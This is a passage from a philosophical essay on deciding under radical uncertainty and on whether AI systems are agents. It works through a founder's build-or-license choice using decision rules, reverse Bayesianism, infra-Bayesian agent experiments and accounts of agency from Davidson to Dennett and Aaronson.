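She could also use the set without assuming the worst. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, choosing one act over another is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. By this standard the founder can reject waiting, because licensing beats it at 0.2 and by more at any higher probability. But she cannot rank building against licensing, because building is better if p is 0.8 (68 to 34) and licensing is better if p is 0.2 (16 to −28). The worst-case rule, which the same paper calls subjective rationality, does rank them, but only by adding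 a pessimism that is not part of her evidence. The objective standard seems to describe her position more accurately, since her evidence rules out waiting but she needs something else to choose between building and licensing.

### When a new possibility turns up

All these rules take the columns as given. Suppose that before she decides, a friend mentions that a rival might give a similar product away:

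| | Customers adopt | Customers do not adopt | Rival gives the product away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −60 | −90 |
| License | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| Wait | 15 | 15 | 15 |

She can apply the rules again. Maximin still favours waiting, and minimax regret still favours licensing, with largest regrets of 105, 60 and 85. Hurwicz's rule at equal weights now favours waiting, and licensing is no longer the best act at any value of α. If she had been using probabilities, she would first need new ones, because Bayes' rule moves probability among the states on her list and the rival was not on it.

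The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this case. When evidence eliminates a state, ordinary updating shares its probability among the remaining states in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø reverse the process, so that each old state gives up the same fraction of its probability to the new one. The ratio between any two old states A and B is then the same before (P₀) and after (P₁) the discovery:

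P₁(A) / P₁(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B)

Suppose the founder began with even odds and gives the new state a probability q. Each old state then has (1 − q)/2, and the expected utilities are:

- Build: 20(1 − q) − 90q = 20 − 110q
- License: 25(1 − q) − 20q = 25 − 45q
- Wait: 15

Licensing is better than waiting only if q is below 10/45, or about 0.22, and building is never the best option. Her decision therefore now depends on q, but the rule only specifies how to rescale her old probabilities and doesn't give a value for q.

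Karni and Vierø also give a procedure for extending the list of states. They define a state as a complete assignment of one outcome to each available act. Two acts and two possible outcomes give four states, and if somebody discovers a third outcome there are nine. A program could write out the new list at once, but it needs the third outcome as an input. Whether a program could also supply that outcome is a separate question. In their example, Columbus could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but could not have listed the discovery of a new continent.

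The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that a rational person must keep the old ratios between probabilities. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests something you had never thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before, and you have not been irrational in changing your mind. Physicists likewise had to rethink older hypotheses about the speed of light after Einstein described special relativity.

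The founder's discovery could work the same way. Firms usually give a product away only when they expect many people to want it. Suppose the thought of a rival doing so makes her consider adoption twice as likely as rejection. If she gives the rival a probability of 0.1, adoption has a probability of 0.6 and rejection 0.3. Building is then worth 33 and licensing 25. If she had kept the even odds, building would be worth 9 and licensing 20.5. Whether she should build or license therefore depends on what she learns about her customers from the discovery, which a rule about ratios cannot take into account.

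Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can split the change into two steps. The founder first adds the new state, keeping the ratios between the old probabilities, and then learns something from it in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a general two-step rule, with reverse Bayesianism as the special case where the second step changes nothing. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, and argues that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can say how to extend beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson, who had anticipated a two-step defence, object that nothing prompts the second step, since the person has received no further evidence after thinking of the new possibility. Their objection succeeds against reverse Bayesianism as a complete rule. A two-step rule is more flexible, but someone still has to work out what the new possibility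 is evidence for.

They are also sceptical of adding a "none of the above" state in advance. To say what this state contains, a person would have to take the set of all possibilities and remove those she can describe, but she does not have access to the full set. They accept that she may still give such a vague state some probability, but see no reason why rationality would require her to.

### A prior that leaves nothing out

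Perhaps a machine could avoid the problem by starting with every possibility. In the early 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a prior that comes close to this. Instead of listing events, it considers every program that could be producing the observations. Feed a universal Turing machine a random string of bits as its program. The prior probability of observing a sequence x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

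M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of q) over every program q whose output begins with x

Each 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and each 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple explanations start with more weight. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, later extended the idea to agents by considering all computable environments, which are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards.

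This list includes every computable possibility, so nothing computable can surprise the agent as relativity would have surprised Newton. Solomonoff also proved that if some program generates the observations, predictions from this prior converge on the correct ones, with a total error that depends on the length of the shortest such program. The weights depend on which universal machine one chooses. This choice becomes unimportant after a long run of data, but a single launch doesn't provide enough data for that.

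A more basic problem is that no algorithm can compute the prior. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually produce x, but some programs run for ever without producing anything more, and Turing's work implies that no general method can identify them all. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to calculate how close the approximation is.

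The other problem is that the agent leaves its own world out of the worlds it considers. No program can use the prior exactly, so a world that contains any agent that does is not computable, and the agent considers only computable worlds. Agents that run on real computers have a similar problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the real world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex as it is, so no set of models that the agent can handle will include a complete description of that world. A Bayesian agent whose models are all wrong still updates its beliefs, and may become confident in one of them.

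### Experiments with worst-case agents

Aryal and colleagues tested a possible remedy. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, combines sets of probabilities with a worst-case rule, as Gilboa and Schmeidler do, and adds a way to learn. The agent holds a set of evaluators. Each has a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and gives a plan with return f the value

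λ · (expected value of f under μ) + b

The agent chooses the plan whose lowest value across the set is highest. When an observation rules out some histories, a Bayesian agent ignores them from then on, while an infra-Bayesian agent adds the value it had expected from them to the offset b. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, which is hard to achieve by just updating each probability in the set. With only one evaluator, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

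The researchers built a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, which they describe as the first working one of this kind. Most of their tests used a two-armed bandit, a simplified slot machine with two levers that pay out at different rates. In a first check with a single evaluator, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

In another test, the agent knew only that the first arm would give a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison had a prior that treated one extreme case as certain, and some of these priors favoured the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian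 agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. They also note that their agent would never switch, even if the first arm kept giving more rewards. They consider this correct because an adversary might be making that arm look attractive.

In the most informative test, the agent had to find out which of two arms gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and which did so 30 per cent of the time. Risky worlds also contained a trap that safe worlds did not, a small chance that the better arm would lose the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead assumed the worst. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected value. The loss is the median shortfall compared with an agent that knew everything about its world.

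| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds it lost about a hundred times as much as the Bayesian agent, because it kept avoiding a trap that was rarely there. Its advantage over an agent with a wrong prior also depends on how wrong that prior is. The reported losses imply that the trap sprang about once in a hundred pulls. At that rate, a Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds even a 5 per cent chance would avoid the better arm once it had identified it.

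Aryal and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. It covers problems with finitely many outcomes, no lasting states and few hypotheses, and they leave open whether the method can scale up. Their bound on the agent's losses grows in proportion to the number of steps. They gave the agent a description of both safe and risky worlds, so it knew a trap was possible but not whether there was one. The experiments therefore involve ambiguity and do not test how such an agent copes with unawareness.

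In a separate test, the agent faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to choose. The agent made the best choice at every level of the predictor's accuracy. This result is relevant to the founder, whose customers may react to what they expect her to do, but the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

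### Whether a machine is itself uncertain

A program can store a range from 0.2 to 0.8 without being in any doubt. The philosopher Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, where the information a system has leaves a question open, from subjective uncertainty, where the system itself has not settled the question. One can occur without the other in both people and machines. A person may be sure that aliens exist on inconclusive evidence. Similarly, suppose people label product reviews as sincere or sarcastic to train a neural network, and they disagree about reviews that say "Thanks a lot". The data leave the matter open, but the trained network may classify every such review as sincere.

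Rosa holds that a number such as 0.85 inside a system counts as subjective uncertainty only if it affects what the system does in the right way. Suppose a network gives a claim a probability of 0.85, and the program around it treats anything above 0.8 as true. The program then draws conclusions from the claim and acts on it without hesitation. Rosa thinks it simpler to say that the system as a whole is not uncertain than to say that it is uncertain and ignores its uncertainty, because no state in it does what uncertainty does, such as making it hesitate or qualify its statements. Rosa accepts that we can then no longer criticise the system for ignoring its doubts, but we can still criticise it for having none when its data warrant them.

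By this standard, the infra-Bayesian agent can reasonably be called uncertain about whether its world is risky, because it avoids the better arm as a result of leaving that question open. An AI agent that told the founder there was a 60 per cent chance of adoption and then signed contracts as if adoption were certain would not count as uncertain about adoption. Rosa sets aside whether such systems are conscious or have minds, so people who think uncertainty requires a mind will regard this as an account of something else.

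Rosa also argues that some uncertainty does not consist of probabilities. A pupil called Maria knows that there are eight planets but cannot name any of them. When her teacher asks which is the largest, she understands the question and is uncertain about the answer, but she has no list of candidates to divide her confidence among. A program can do something similar by storing a question it has failed to answer and letting that affect what it does next. If Rosa is right, a system can be uncertain without a list of possibilities, which removes one reason for thinking that machines can face only ambiguity. However, storing a question does not give the system a way to choose.

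### Choosing among the rules

A program can apply each of these rules, but somebody has to choose which one to use and supply a value for α or a range of probabilities, because the table does not contain this information. Textbook advice tends to describe the kind of person each rule suits. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends minimax regret to elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision afterwards. It recommends choosing the act with the best possible outcome to people who could make large gains, such as those who work with intellectual property. The founder holds a patent and also answers to investors, so both recommendations seem to fit her. Judgement here means deciding what kind of situation she is in, which she has to do to follow the advice.

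This suggests an argument against machine judgement. A program could use a further rule to choose among the rules, but somebody has to choose that rule too. A further rule that selects the one with the highest expected utility needs the missing probabilities, and one that selects for the best worst case already assumes maximin. At some point the choice has to come from something other than a stated rule. On this view a program has only stated rules, so the judgement belongs to whoever designed it.

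People have no agreed rule for deciding without probabilities either, though specialists have compared the criteria since 1951. Two founders with the same table and the same evidence might choose differently, and neither could prove the other wrong. If the lack of a final rule showed that machines cannot judge, it would show the same about people.

Someone who accepts the argument can answer that people do not need a final rule, because they use judgement when they have no further rule to apply. That may be true, but the regress shows only that a chain of explicit rules cannot justify its own starting point. It leaves open whether an algorithm could carry out whatever process settles the matter in a person's head. A trained neural network also does not choose by a rule that its designers wrote down, so if it chooses maximin in a particular case, they need not have already made that decision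 for it.

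## What makes a system an agent

A trained neural network may follow maximin without having chosen it, even if nobody else chose it either. A river also ends up in one channel rather than another without making a choice. Philosophers of action try to distinguish what a person does from what merely happens to her. A woman is acting when she raises her hand to greet a friend, but not when a magnetic pulse to her brain makes it go up, even if the two movements look alike.

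Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* points out that asking which of a system's movements are actions presupposes that the system can act at all. Philosophers have rarely discussed whether a system can act, because they have mostly studied healthy adults, who obviously can. Computer scientists tend to assume an answer. For example, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, but does not defend the claim that such systems act.

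Five cases help to compare the main accounts of agency:

- A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets colder than a set temperature.
- A sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system, swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself.
- A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by wandering around it, and starts up when it detects enough dust.
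- A company owns property, signs contracts and can outlive all its members.
- A language-model agent runs the founder's business and can sign contracts for her.

### Acting for reasons

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used the question "Why?" to pick out intentional actions. A founder asked why she is phoning a factory can answer that she wants a price for the casing, and if asked why she wants that, that she is deciding whether to build. Her answers show how one act serves another. If someone asks why she is drumming her fingers and she says she hadn't noticed, she was not doing it intentionally. She can act intentionally without having gone over her reasons beforehand, but she must be able to give them from her own point of view.

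The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason for an action must also cause it. He took a reason to be a desire or similar attitude, together with a belief that the act will serve it. The founder may want to please her father and know that licensing would please him, yet license only because she needs the cash. Both reasons would justify the act, but on Davidson's account her actual reason is the need for cash, because that is what caused her to license.

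Davidson later showed that this is not enough. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not drop the other man on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that a reason must cause an action in the right way, and doubted that anyone could say what that way is.

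Software can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the founder's AI agent has the goal of ending a contract with a supplier, and works out that missing a payment would end it. It writes such a long plan for missing the payment that the program runs out of memory and crashes. The crash stops the payment and the contract ends, so the goal caused the result, but by accident.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that an agent must guide a movement as it happens and be ready to correct it. This excludes both examples as actions, since neither the climber nor the crashed program could have corrected anything. But a thermostat also corrects the temperature, so guidance does not show that a system has reasons. Guidance is useful for distinguishing action from accident in a system that already has them.

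Davidson thought that only a creature with language could have beliefs, and only as part of a large web of other beliefs. That rules out the thermostat, the larva and the vacuum cleaner. Many philosophers now think this is too strict. Tyler Burge, whom Wong discusses, holds that even some single-celled organisms act when the whole organism coordinates its behaviour, so the larva may act without having reasons. A company fits the reasons account better. Its directors can record why they decided to close a factory, and the staff then act on those reasons.

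The language-model agent can answer "Why?" at any length, but a model trained on millions of explanations could write a plausible one whatever had actually produced its action. People also sometimes give sincere but mistaken explanations of what they did. Davidson's condition suggests a check. Suppose the agent's stated reason for licensing the product is that cash was short. The founder can run it again with the same information except for a healthy bank balance. If it still licenses the product and gives some other reason, the cash shortage probably did not cause its original decision. This check is easier to run on a program than on a person. It does not settle whether the agent meets Anscombe's condition, because a system could respond to reasons without knowing, from its own point of view, what it is doing.

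### Plans that bind over time

Beliefs and desires do not fully explain how people act over weeks or years. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a state separate from both, and works as part of a plan. Once the founder intends to launch in spring, she stops weighing spring against autumn. She looks for ways to be ready in time and rejects options that conflict with the launch, such as a long trip in March. Her plan is also partial, since she can decide the price later.

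According to Bratman, people need plans because they have little time and limited information, and must coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Uncertainty makes this need greater. The founder cannot decide in advance what to do in every situation, as Savage's "Look before you leap" would require. A partial plan lets her decide now what others have to rely on and leave other decisions until they arise. The plan works only if it is fairly stable, so she cannot reconsider the launch every morning, but she should reconsider it if a rival gives the product away. There is no formula for deciding which changes are important enough to justify reconsidering.

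A thermostat and a larva have no plans. A vacuum cleaner may follow a route, but it has no competing projects that the route could rule out. Companies have budgets and contracts, which hold their managers to earlier decisions. A language-model agent can write a plan, store it and work through it. Whether that plan is an intention in Bratman's sense depends on how it affects later steps, because a stored plan is just more text in the model's input. If any new email can displace the plan, the agent is not committed to it.

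### A profile of capacities

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, computer scientist Joyce Chai and philosopher Peter Railton (2025) describe agency as a set of seven capacities that come in degrees, rather than looking for a single dividing line. The table illustrates each capacity with two of the five cases.

| Capacity | What it is | Robot vacuum cleaner | Language-model agent |
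|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available behaviours | A map of the room and the level of dust | Messages, accounts and a list of tools |
| Goal-directedness | Having or acquiring goals and using one's resources to pursue them | A clean floor | Whatever the founder asks for |
| Expectation | Giving the available behaviours expected values | Very little | Estimates of how each option would turn out |
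| Decision-making | Selecting and starting a behaviour by expected value or some other criterion | When to start and stop | Which firm to approach and what to offer |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time | Very little | Plans with many steps |
| Learning | Noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations | Changes to the map | Changes of approach during a task |
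| Autonomy | Using the other six without outside control | Cleans unattended | Depends on what the founder permits |

A system that gives one of a few fixed responses to a stimulus has almost none of this. Chai and Railton give the examples of a nerve cell and a motion-detecting light switch, and a simple thermostat is similar. They see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as we remember how limited they are. A speck of dust might follow the same path across a room as the vacuum cleaner, but only the vacuum cleaner's path depends on its using information to get something done.

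Companies have many more of the features of an agent. They can pursue goals that none of their members hold, and a court can fine them or break them up. Chai and Railton use this to answer the objection that an AI system has no unified self. They accept that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, but argue that a company also has no single mind and can still follow or violate norms. They conclude that rules for AI will have to take its agency "seriously as agency".

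Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which are mainly free to choose sub-goals and ways of reaching them. Agents in nature also revise their final goals. Chai and Railton do not think that a goal from outside disqualifies a system from being an agent, and that seems right, since an employee who carries out someone else's project is still acting. They consider present models' ability to reason about what would happen in hypothetical cases "relatively shallow".

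On their list, expectation means giving each behaviour an expected value, which the founder cannot do under radical uncertainty because she lacks probabilities or possibilities. She is still an agent, because their definition of decision-making allows for "other criteria", but the list doesn't specify what those criteria are. Learning helps somewhat. Chai and Railton describe every exercise of agency as also an experiment, because the result can contradict what the agent expected. A system that expects orders from kitchens and gets them from hospitals has evidence that its picture of the market is wrong, though it still has to find a better one.

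A profile also shows only to what degree and in which respects a system is an agent, not whether it is one. That is enough for many purposes, but someone who wants to know whether the founder or the program signed the contract needs a yes-or-no answer.

### Agency as something observers attribute

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead from how we predict behaviour. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, which Dennett called the physical stance, or from what it is for, which he called the design stance. The design stance is usually enough for a thermostat, since anyone who knows its function can predict what it will do without tracing the circuit. For some systems neither stance works well, and we do better to assume that the system has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. If we know that Krisztina loves Handel, to use Wong's example,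 we can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera house stages *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her neurons.

For Dennett, a system is an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well and we would miss something without it. A scientist who could calculate the path of every particle in Krisztina's body would still miss the pattern she shares with everyone else who buys opera tickets. Dennett thought such patterns were real, so whether a system is an agent is not just up to the observer.

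The design stance also works for the larva, if we count evolution as a designer, and for nearly everything the vacuum cleaner does. It works badly for a company, because we can predict more from knowing that a firm wants to keep a rival out of Norway than from knowing that it exists to make a profit. The language-model agent may be the clearest example of this problem. Nobody can predict its next email from its billions of weights, and its design is not much more help because nobody wrote its rules. The founder can still predict much of what it does by assuming that it wants to close the deal and believes the other side is in a hurry.

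People apply the intentional stance too readily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as chasing and bullying one another. Dennett can reply that a system counts as an agent only if the stance predicts its behaviour successfully. A harder objection is that the same behaviour could come from a mechanism that we would not accept as agency. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an unimaginably large table. The intentional stance would predict its replies very well, but most people who learned how the machine worked would stop thinking that it meant anything by them.

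Some social scientists go further than Dennett and treat attribution as all there is to agency. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* argues that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes give to things, in particular social settings, rather than a property that a model could have more or less of. Some languages mark this status in their grammar, with one form for the boy in "the boy threw the rock" and another for the boy in "the boy fell". The paper cites an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. It also warns that companies can benefit from calling their products agents, because the blame for any harm may then move from the developer to the software.

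That warning deserves attention, but the products may still be agents, just as a company can be an agent while its directors remain liable for what it does. The account also fits the larva poorly, since the larva swam towards light long before anyone could give it a status. Timaite and Castelle explain how people come to treat something as an agent, and courts may need little more than that to decide who pays when the founder's program signs a bad contract. But their account cannot establish whether people who treat the program as an agent are mistaken.

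### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that language models are agents but denies that they are intelligent. He thinks engineers have built systems that can act successfully without needing to understand. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, traces this view to a 2004 definition by Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in which an agent is a system within an environment that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on it. Floridi and Sanders noted that this definition does not distinguish a man from an earthquake.

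Van Lier objects that a word covering both Jan and earthquakes adds nothing to "cause" or "force". All five cases would qualify, and so would a falling rock. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson uses an equally broad definition, under which agents are "any vector of change", including chemical agents. The breadth doesn't weaken her argument, because she rests no conclusion on it. She ties responsibility to the narrower idea of a moral agent, whom a society holds answerable. She also says that chatbots are "by no means autonomous".

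The critique is less damaging to Floridi than it looks, because in their 2004 paper Floridi and Sanders called the definition van Lier quotes too abstract for their purpose and added three conditions. The system must respond to its environment, and it must be able to change its state without an outside stimulus and to change the rules by which it does so. An earthquake does not meet these conditions, and neither does an ordinary thermostat, because its rule never changes. A vacuum cleaner that learns a new map arguably meets all three, as does a language-model agent that adjusts its approach as it works. Understanding is not among the conditions, so Floridi can still hold that agency does not require it.

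Van Lier prefers to define an agent as something that things can be "up to". Her example of a difficult case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses and a robot carries out the experiments. The laboratory is autonomous compared with older equipment, but it works within a narrow field and follows a procedure that people set, so we could also call it higher-level automation. Van Lier leaves this case open. The case shows that her definition still needs a way to tell when a decision is up to the system and when the system merely carries it out.

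She also argued in 2023 that a language model did not act alone, since a person had to write the prompt, check the text and ask for corrections. On her view, the agent was the person and the model together. That described chatbots well, but it is less true of a program that negotiates overnight while the founder sleeps, even though the founder gave it the goal.

### Whether artificial systems act at all

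Wong sorts these accounts into architectural ones, on which agency depends on a system's internal organisation, and behavioural ones, on which it depends on whether the system behaves like an agent. The reasons account is architectural because it requires a capacity to reason. The view that agents must be living things, or organised like them, is also architectural. Dennett's account is behavioural, as is Turing's proposal that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner cannot tell its written conversation from a person's.

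Wong thinks we can't identify agents by architecture or behaviour alone. If we start from the architecture of familiar agents, we may exclude a system only because it is built differently, and nobody has shown that other designs could not support agency. People who start from behaviour attribute agency too easily, and would withdraw the attribution if they found nothing suitable inside the system. Wong's conclusion that we need both kinds of evidence is convincing, and Block's lookup table supports it.

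Wong found the evidence on ChatGPT mixed. In one experiment, judges identified GPT-4 as human 54 per cent of the time and actual humans as human 67 per cent of the time. On the architectural side, training by reward gives a system something like goals, because it learns to produce outputs based on their consequences. But Wong also gave weight to ChatGPT's poor results on tests such as ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require abstraction. ChatGPT seemed to have a broad ability without the narrower ones that it depends on in people and animals.

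That last reason for doubt has mostly gone. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored far above earlier models on the first version of ARC, and later models have done well on a harder version. ARC's puzzles were better evidence about intelligence than about agency, since a sponge larva would score nothing on them. Wong's other reason for doubt still applies, because researchers do not understand well enough how a trained network produces its behaviour. Reward shapes a network during training, but that does not settle which goals, if any, the trained network has.

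### When reasons run out

Under radical uncertainty, an agent's reasons often do not settle what it should do. Swanepoel and Corks (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* that people can then create a reason by an act of will, and that AI cannot. They rely on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone choosing between careers as a trapeze artist and a philosopher. The person has gone through every consideration, and the reasons on each side are equally good. She could toss a coin, but that seems wrong for such an important choice. She could go through the reasons again. Or she could commit herself to one consideration, such as her secret love of sequins, and so make it her reason for joining the circus. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason, as opposed to the given reasons that the person already had.

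The argument about AI then runs as follows:

1. Making decisions is part of what agency consists in.
2. When given reasons tie, an agent can create a voluntarist reason and act on it.
3. The ability to do this is a hallmark of agency.
4. AI systems break ties by logic, by mathematics, by an arbitrary rule or at random.
5. None of these methods creates a voluntarist reason.
6. Present AI systems therefore lack a hallmark of agency.

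The evidence for the fourth premise comes from classifiers, networks that sort things into categories. Several networks may vote on whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. If the vote is tied, the program can pick the animal that was more common in its training data, compare the networks' confidence, find the most similar known picture, follow the network with the lowest index number, or generate a random number.

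A tied vote on whether an animal is a dog is the wrong kind of tie, because there is a fact about whether it is a dog and the votes are evidence about that fact. Someone who decided by an act of will that the animal was a dog would be making a mistake, not exercising her agency fully. Chang's example concerns what to do, where there may be no such fact. Swanepoel and Corks give a practical example, in which a manager has two equally good candidates for a job and makes membership of a debating club her reason for hiring one, but they do not examine a program that chooses between actions. A language-model agent in the manager's place could name the debating club as its reason, store that reason and act consistently with it for months.

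Swanepoel and Corks would reply that naming a reason is not the same as willing one. They draw on the philosopher David Velleman, who holds that an agent wants to make sense of itself, and on the claim that a being with no "I" cannot want anything. The fifth premise therefore rests on the assumption that AI systems have no self of the required kind. Swanepoel and Corks mostly assert this, and the facts about tie-breaking add little support, so the argument gives a reader who doubts the assumption no new reason to accept it.

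It is also hard to say what willing a reason adds to picking one. If the manager had some ground for favouring one candidate's debating club over the other's chess prize, her given reasons had not run out. If she had none, her choice of reason looks as arbitrary as a coin toss. Chang's best answer is that a commitment changes what comes afterwards. A person who has committed herself to the circus has a reason to train, and to turn down a lectureship next year, that a coin toss would not have given her. This seems right, and it makes the voluntarist reason resemble one of Bratman's plans. It also suggests checking whether a choice that a machine made without sufficient reason governs what it does later.

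The third premise is too strong. Someone who always tossed a coin when her reasons were equal would still be acting when she walked to work. At most, creating reasons is a mark of the fuller agency that adults have.

In one respect the argument applies more widely than Swanepoel and Corks claim. Exact ties are rare, and a small improvement to either option breaks them. But if the founder knows only that the probability of adoption lies between 0.2 and 0.8, she cannot rank building against licensing, and a small improvement doesn't change that. Suppose the licensee improves its offer so that licensing is worth one point more whatever happens. Building is still better at 0.8, by 68 to 35, and licensing is still better at 0.2, by 17 to −28, so she was not facing a tie. Radical uncertainty produces many choices like this, which weighing the reasons more carefully will not settle. If commitment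 is how people get past such choices, it matters much more than it would if it only settled ties.

### Copies, reruns and prediction

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) suggests that people and programs also differ in what he calls Knightian freedom, after Frank Knight. A system has this freedom if no outside observer could, without destroying it, give reliable probabilities for what it will do, even with the best technology that the laws of physics allow. Ordinary randomness does not count. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability exactly, so its decay involves only risk.

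Human beings might have this kind of freedom because of the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which shows that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Some particles have been travelling in unknown states since shortly after the Big Bang. If they affect the channels that determine whether a neuron fires, and if the brain amplifies such small effects, they could tip a person's decision in a way that no predictor could assign a probability to. Both conditions are open scientific questions. Perhaps only the firing of neurons matters, in which case a sufficiently good scan would capture everything relevant. Aaronson says he is sceptical of this picture and claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it.

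Anyone who has the code, weights, inputs and random numbers for a program on a digital computer can run it again and get the same result, or change the random numbers and count how often each result occurs. Aaronson concludes in his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* that an AI system "never really 'commits' to anything", because we can always rewind it and get another poem just as good. He thinks connecting the program to a source of quantum noise would not change this, because the program would behave just as intelligently without it.

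Aaronson separates two things people mean by free will: that a choice is free from outside determination, and that the person wills it. He discusses only the first. The accounts of agency above are mostly about the second, and none of them requires unpredictability. In Dennett's account, predictability even supports agency, since we regard Krisztina as an agent partly because we can predict that she will go to the opera. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to devise infra-Bayesianism, commented under Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella* that the link between human specialness and unpredictability struck her as odd. Aaronson would answer that once a machine has predicted all of someone's choices, it is hard to see why we should still call them free. That is a serious challenge to free will, but the person would still have made those choices for reasons.

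We should also distinguish the founder's uncertainty about her market from an observer's uncertainty about the founder, which is Aaronson's concern. The two are easy to confuse because both can be called "Knightian". A program that its developers can predict perfectly could still face a market for which neither it nor they have any probabilities. Being predictable therefore does not free a system from radical uncertainty or make it better at dealing with it.

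The point about commitment is stronger, but it applies better to poems than to contracts. Suppose the founder's agent signs a licence with another firm. Even if she reruns the program and it refuses to sign, the other firm still holds the signed licence. Aaronson concedes that his argument is in a sense unfair to AI, because a system could commit itself if people agreed not to look at what else it might have produced. An agent that acts in the world does not need that agreement, because its earlier actions limit what it can do next, as a person's do.

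Copying raises a problem about who is acting. If a thousand copies of the agent receive the same information, and six hundred would license while four hundred would build, it is unclear whether "the agent" has decided anything until one of them acts. We could say that each running copy is a separate agent, which fits the fact that each builds up its own record of promises and plans. We could also say that the model is the agent and has only a tendency to license. On the second view, its choice when reasons don't settle the matter looks more like a weighted random draw than a commitment.

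### Which accounts AI agents satisfy

Present AI agents clearly satisfy the broad definitions, including the stricter version with Floridi and Sanders's three conditions. They also satisfy Dennett's, because people who work with them predict their behaviour best by treating them as having goals and beliefs. They fit Chai and Railton's list much more fully than a larva or a vacuum cleaner does, and are weakest in autonomy over their final goals. On a purely social account, they are agents in some settings but not others. Someone who denies that these systems act has to reject all these accounts or show that the accounts describe something less than agency. Block's lookup table gives some support for such a challenge to Dennett's account, although a trained network is not a lookup table.

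The more demanding accounts of agency require capacities that we can investigate one at a time. On Davidson's account, whether an AI system is an agent depends on whether the reasons it gives direct its behaviour. On Bratman's, it depends on whether the system keeps its plans when something tempting but unimportant comes up, and changes them when something important does. On Anscombe's, it depends on a kind of self-knowledge that is difficult to test in a system trained on what people say about themselves. On Swanepoel and Corks's, it depends on whether the system can make a reason its own, and some philosophers and biologists hold that nothing can do this unless its own survival depends on what it does.

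Any account that counts the larva as an agent must allow for agency without judgement, because the larva anchors itself to whatever its sensors register as a reef and cannot consider whether it is on one.

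## What judgement is, and how it differs from calculation

To consider whether it was really on a reef, the larva would have to compare what its sensors register with what a reef is. People call this ability judgement, but they also use the word for several other abilities, and a machine could have some of these abilities without the rest.

The founder's case helps distinguish judgement from calculation. Suppose her kitchen device keeps food at a steady temperature, but most orders come from hospitals, which use it to store medicines.

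### One word for several abilities

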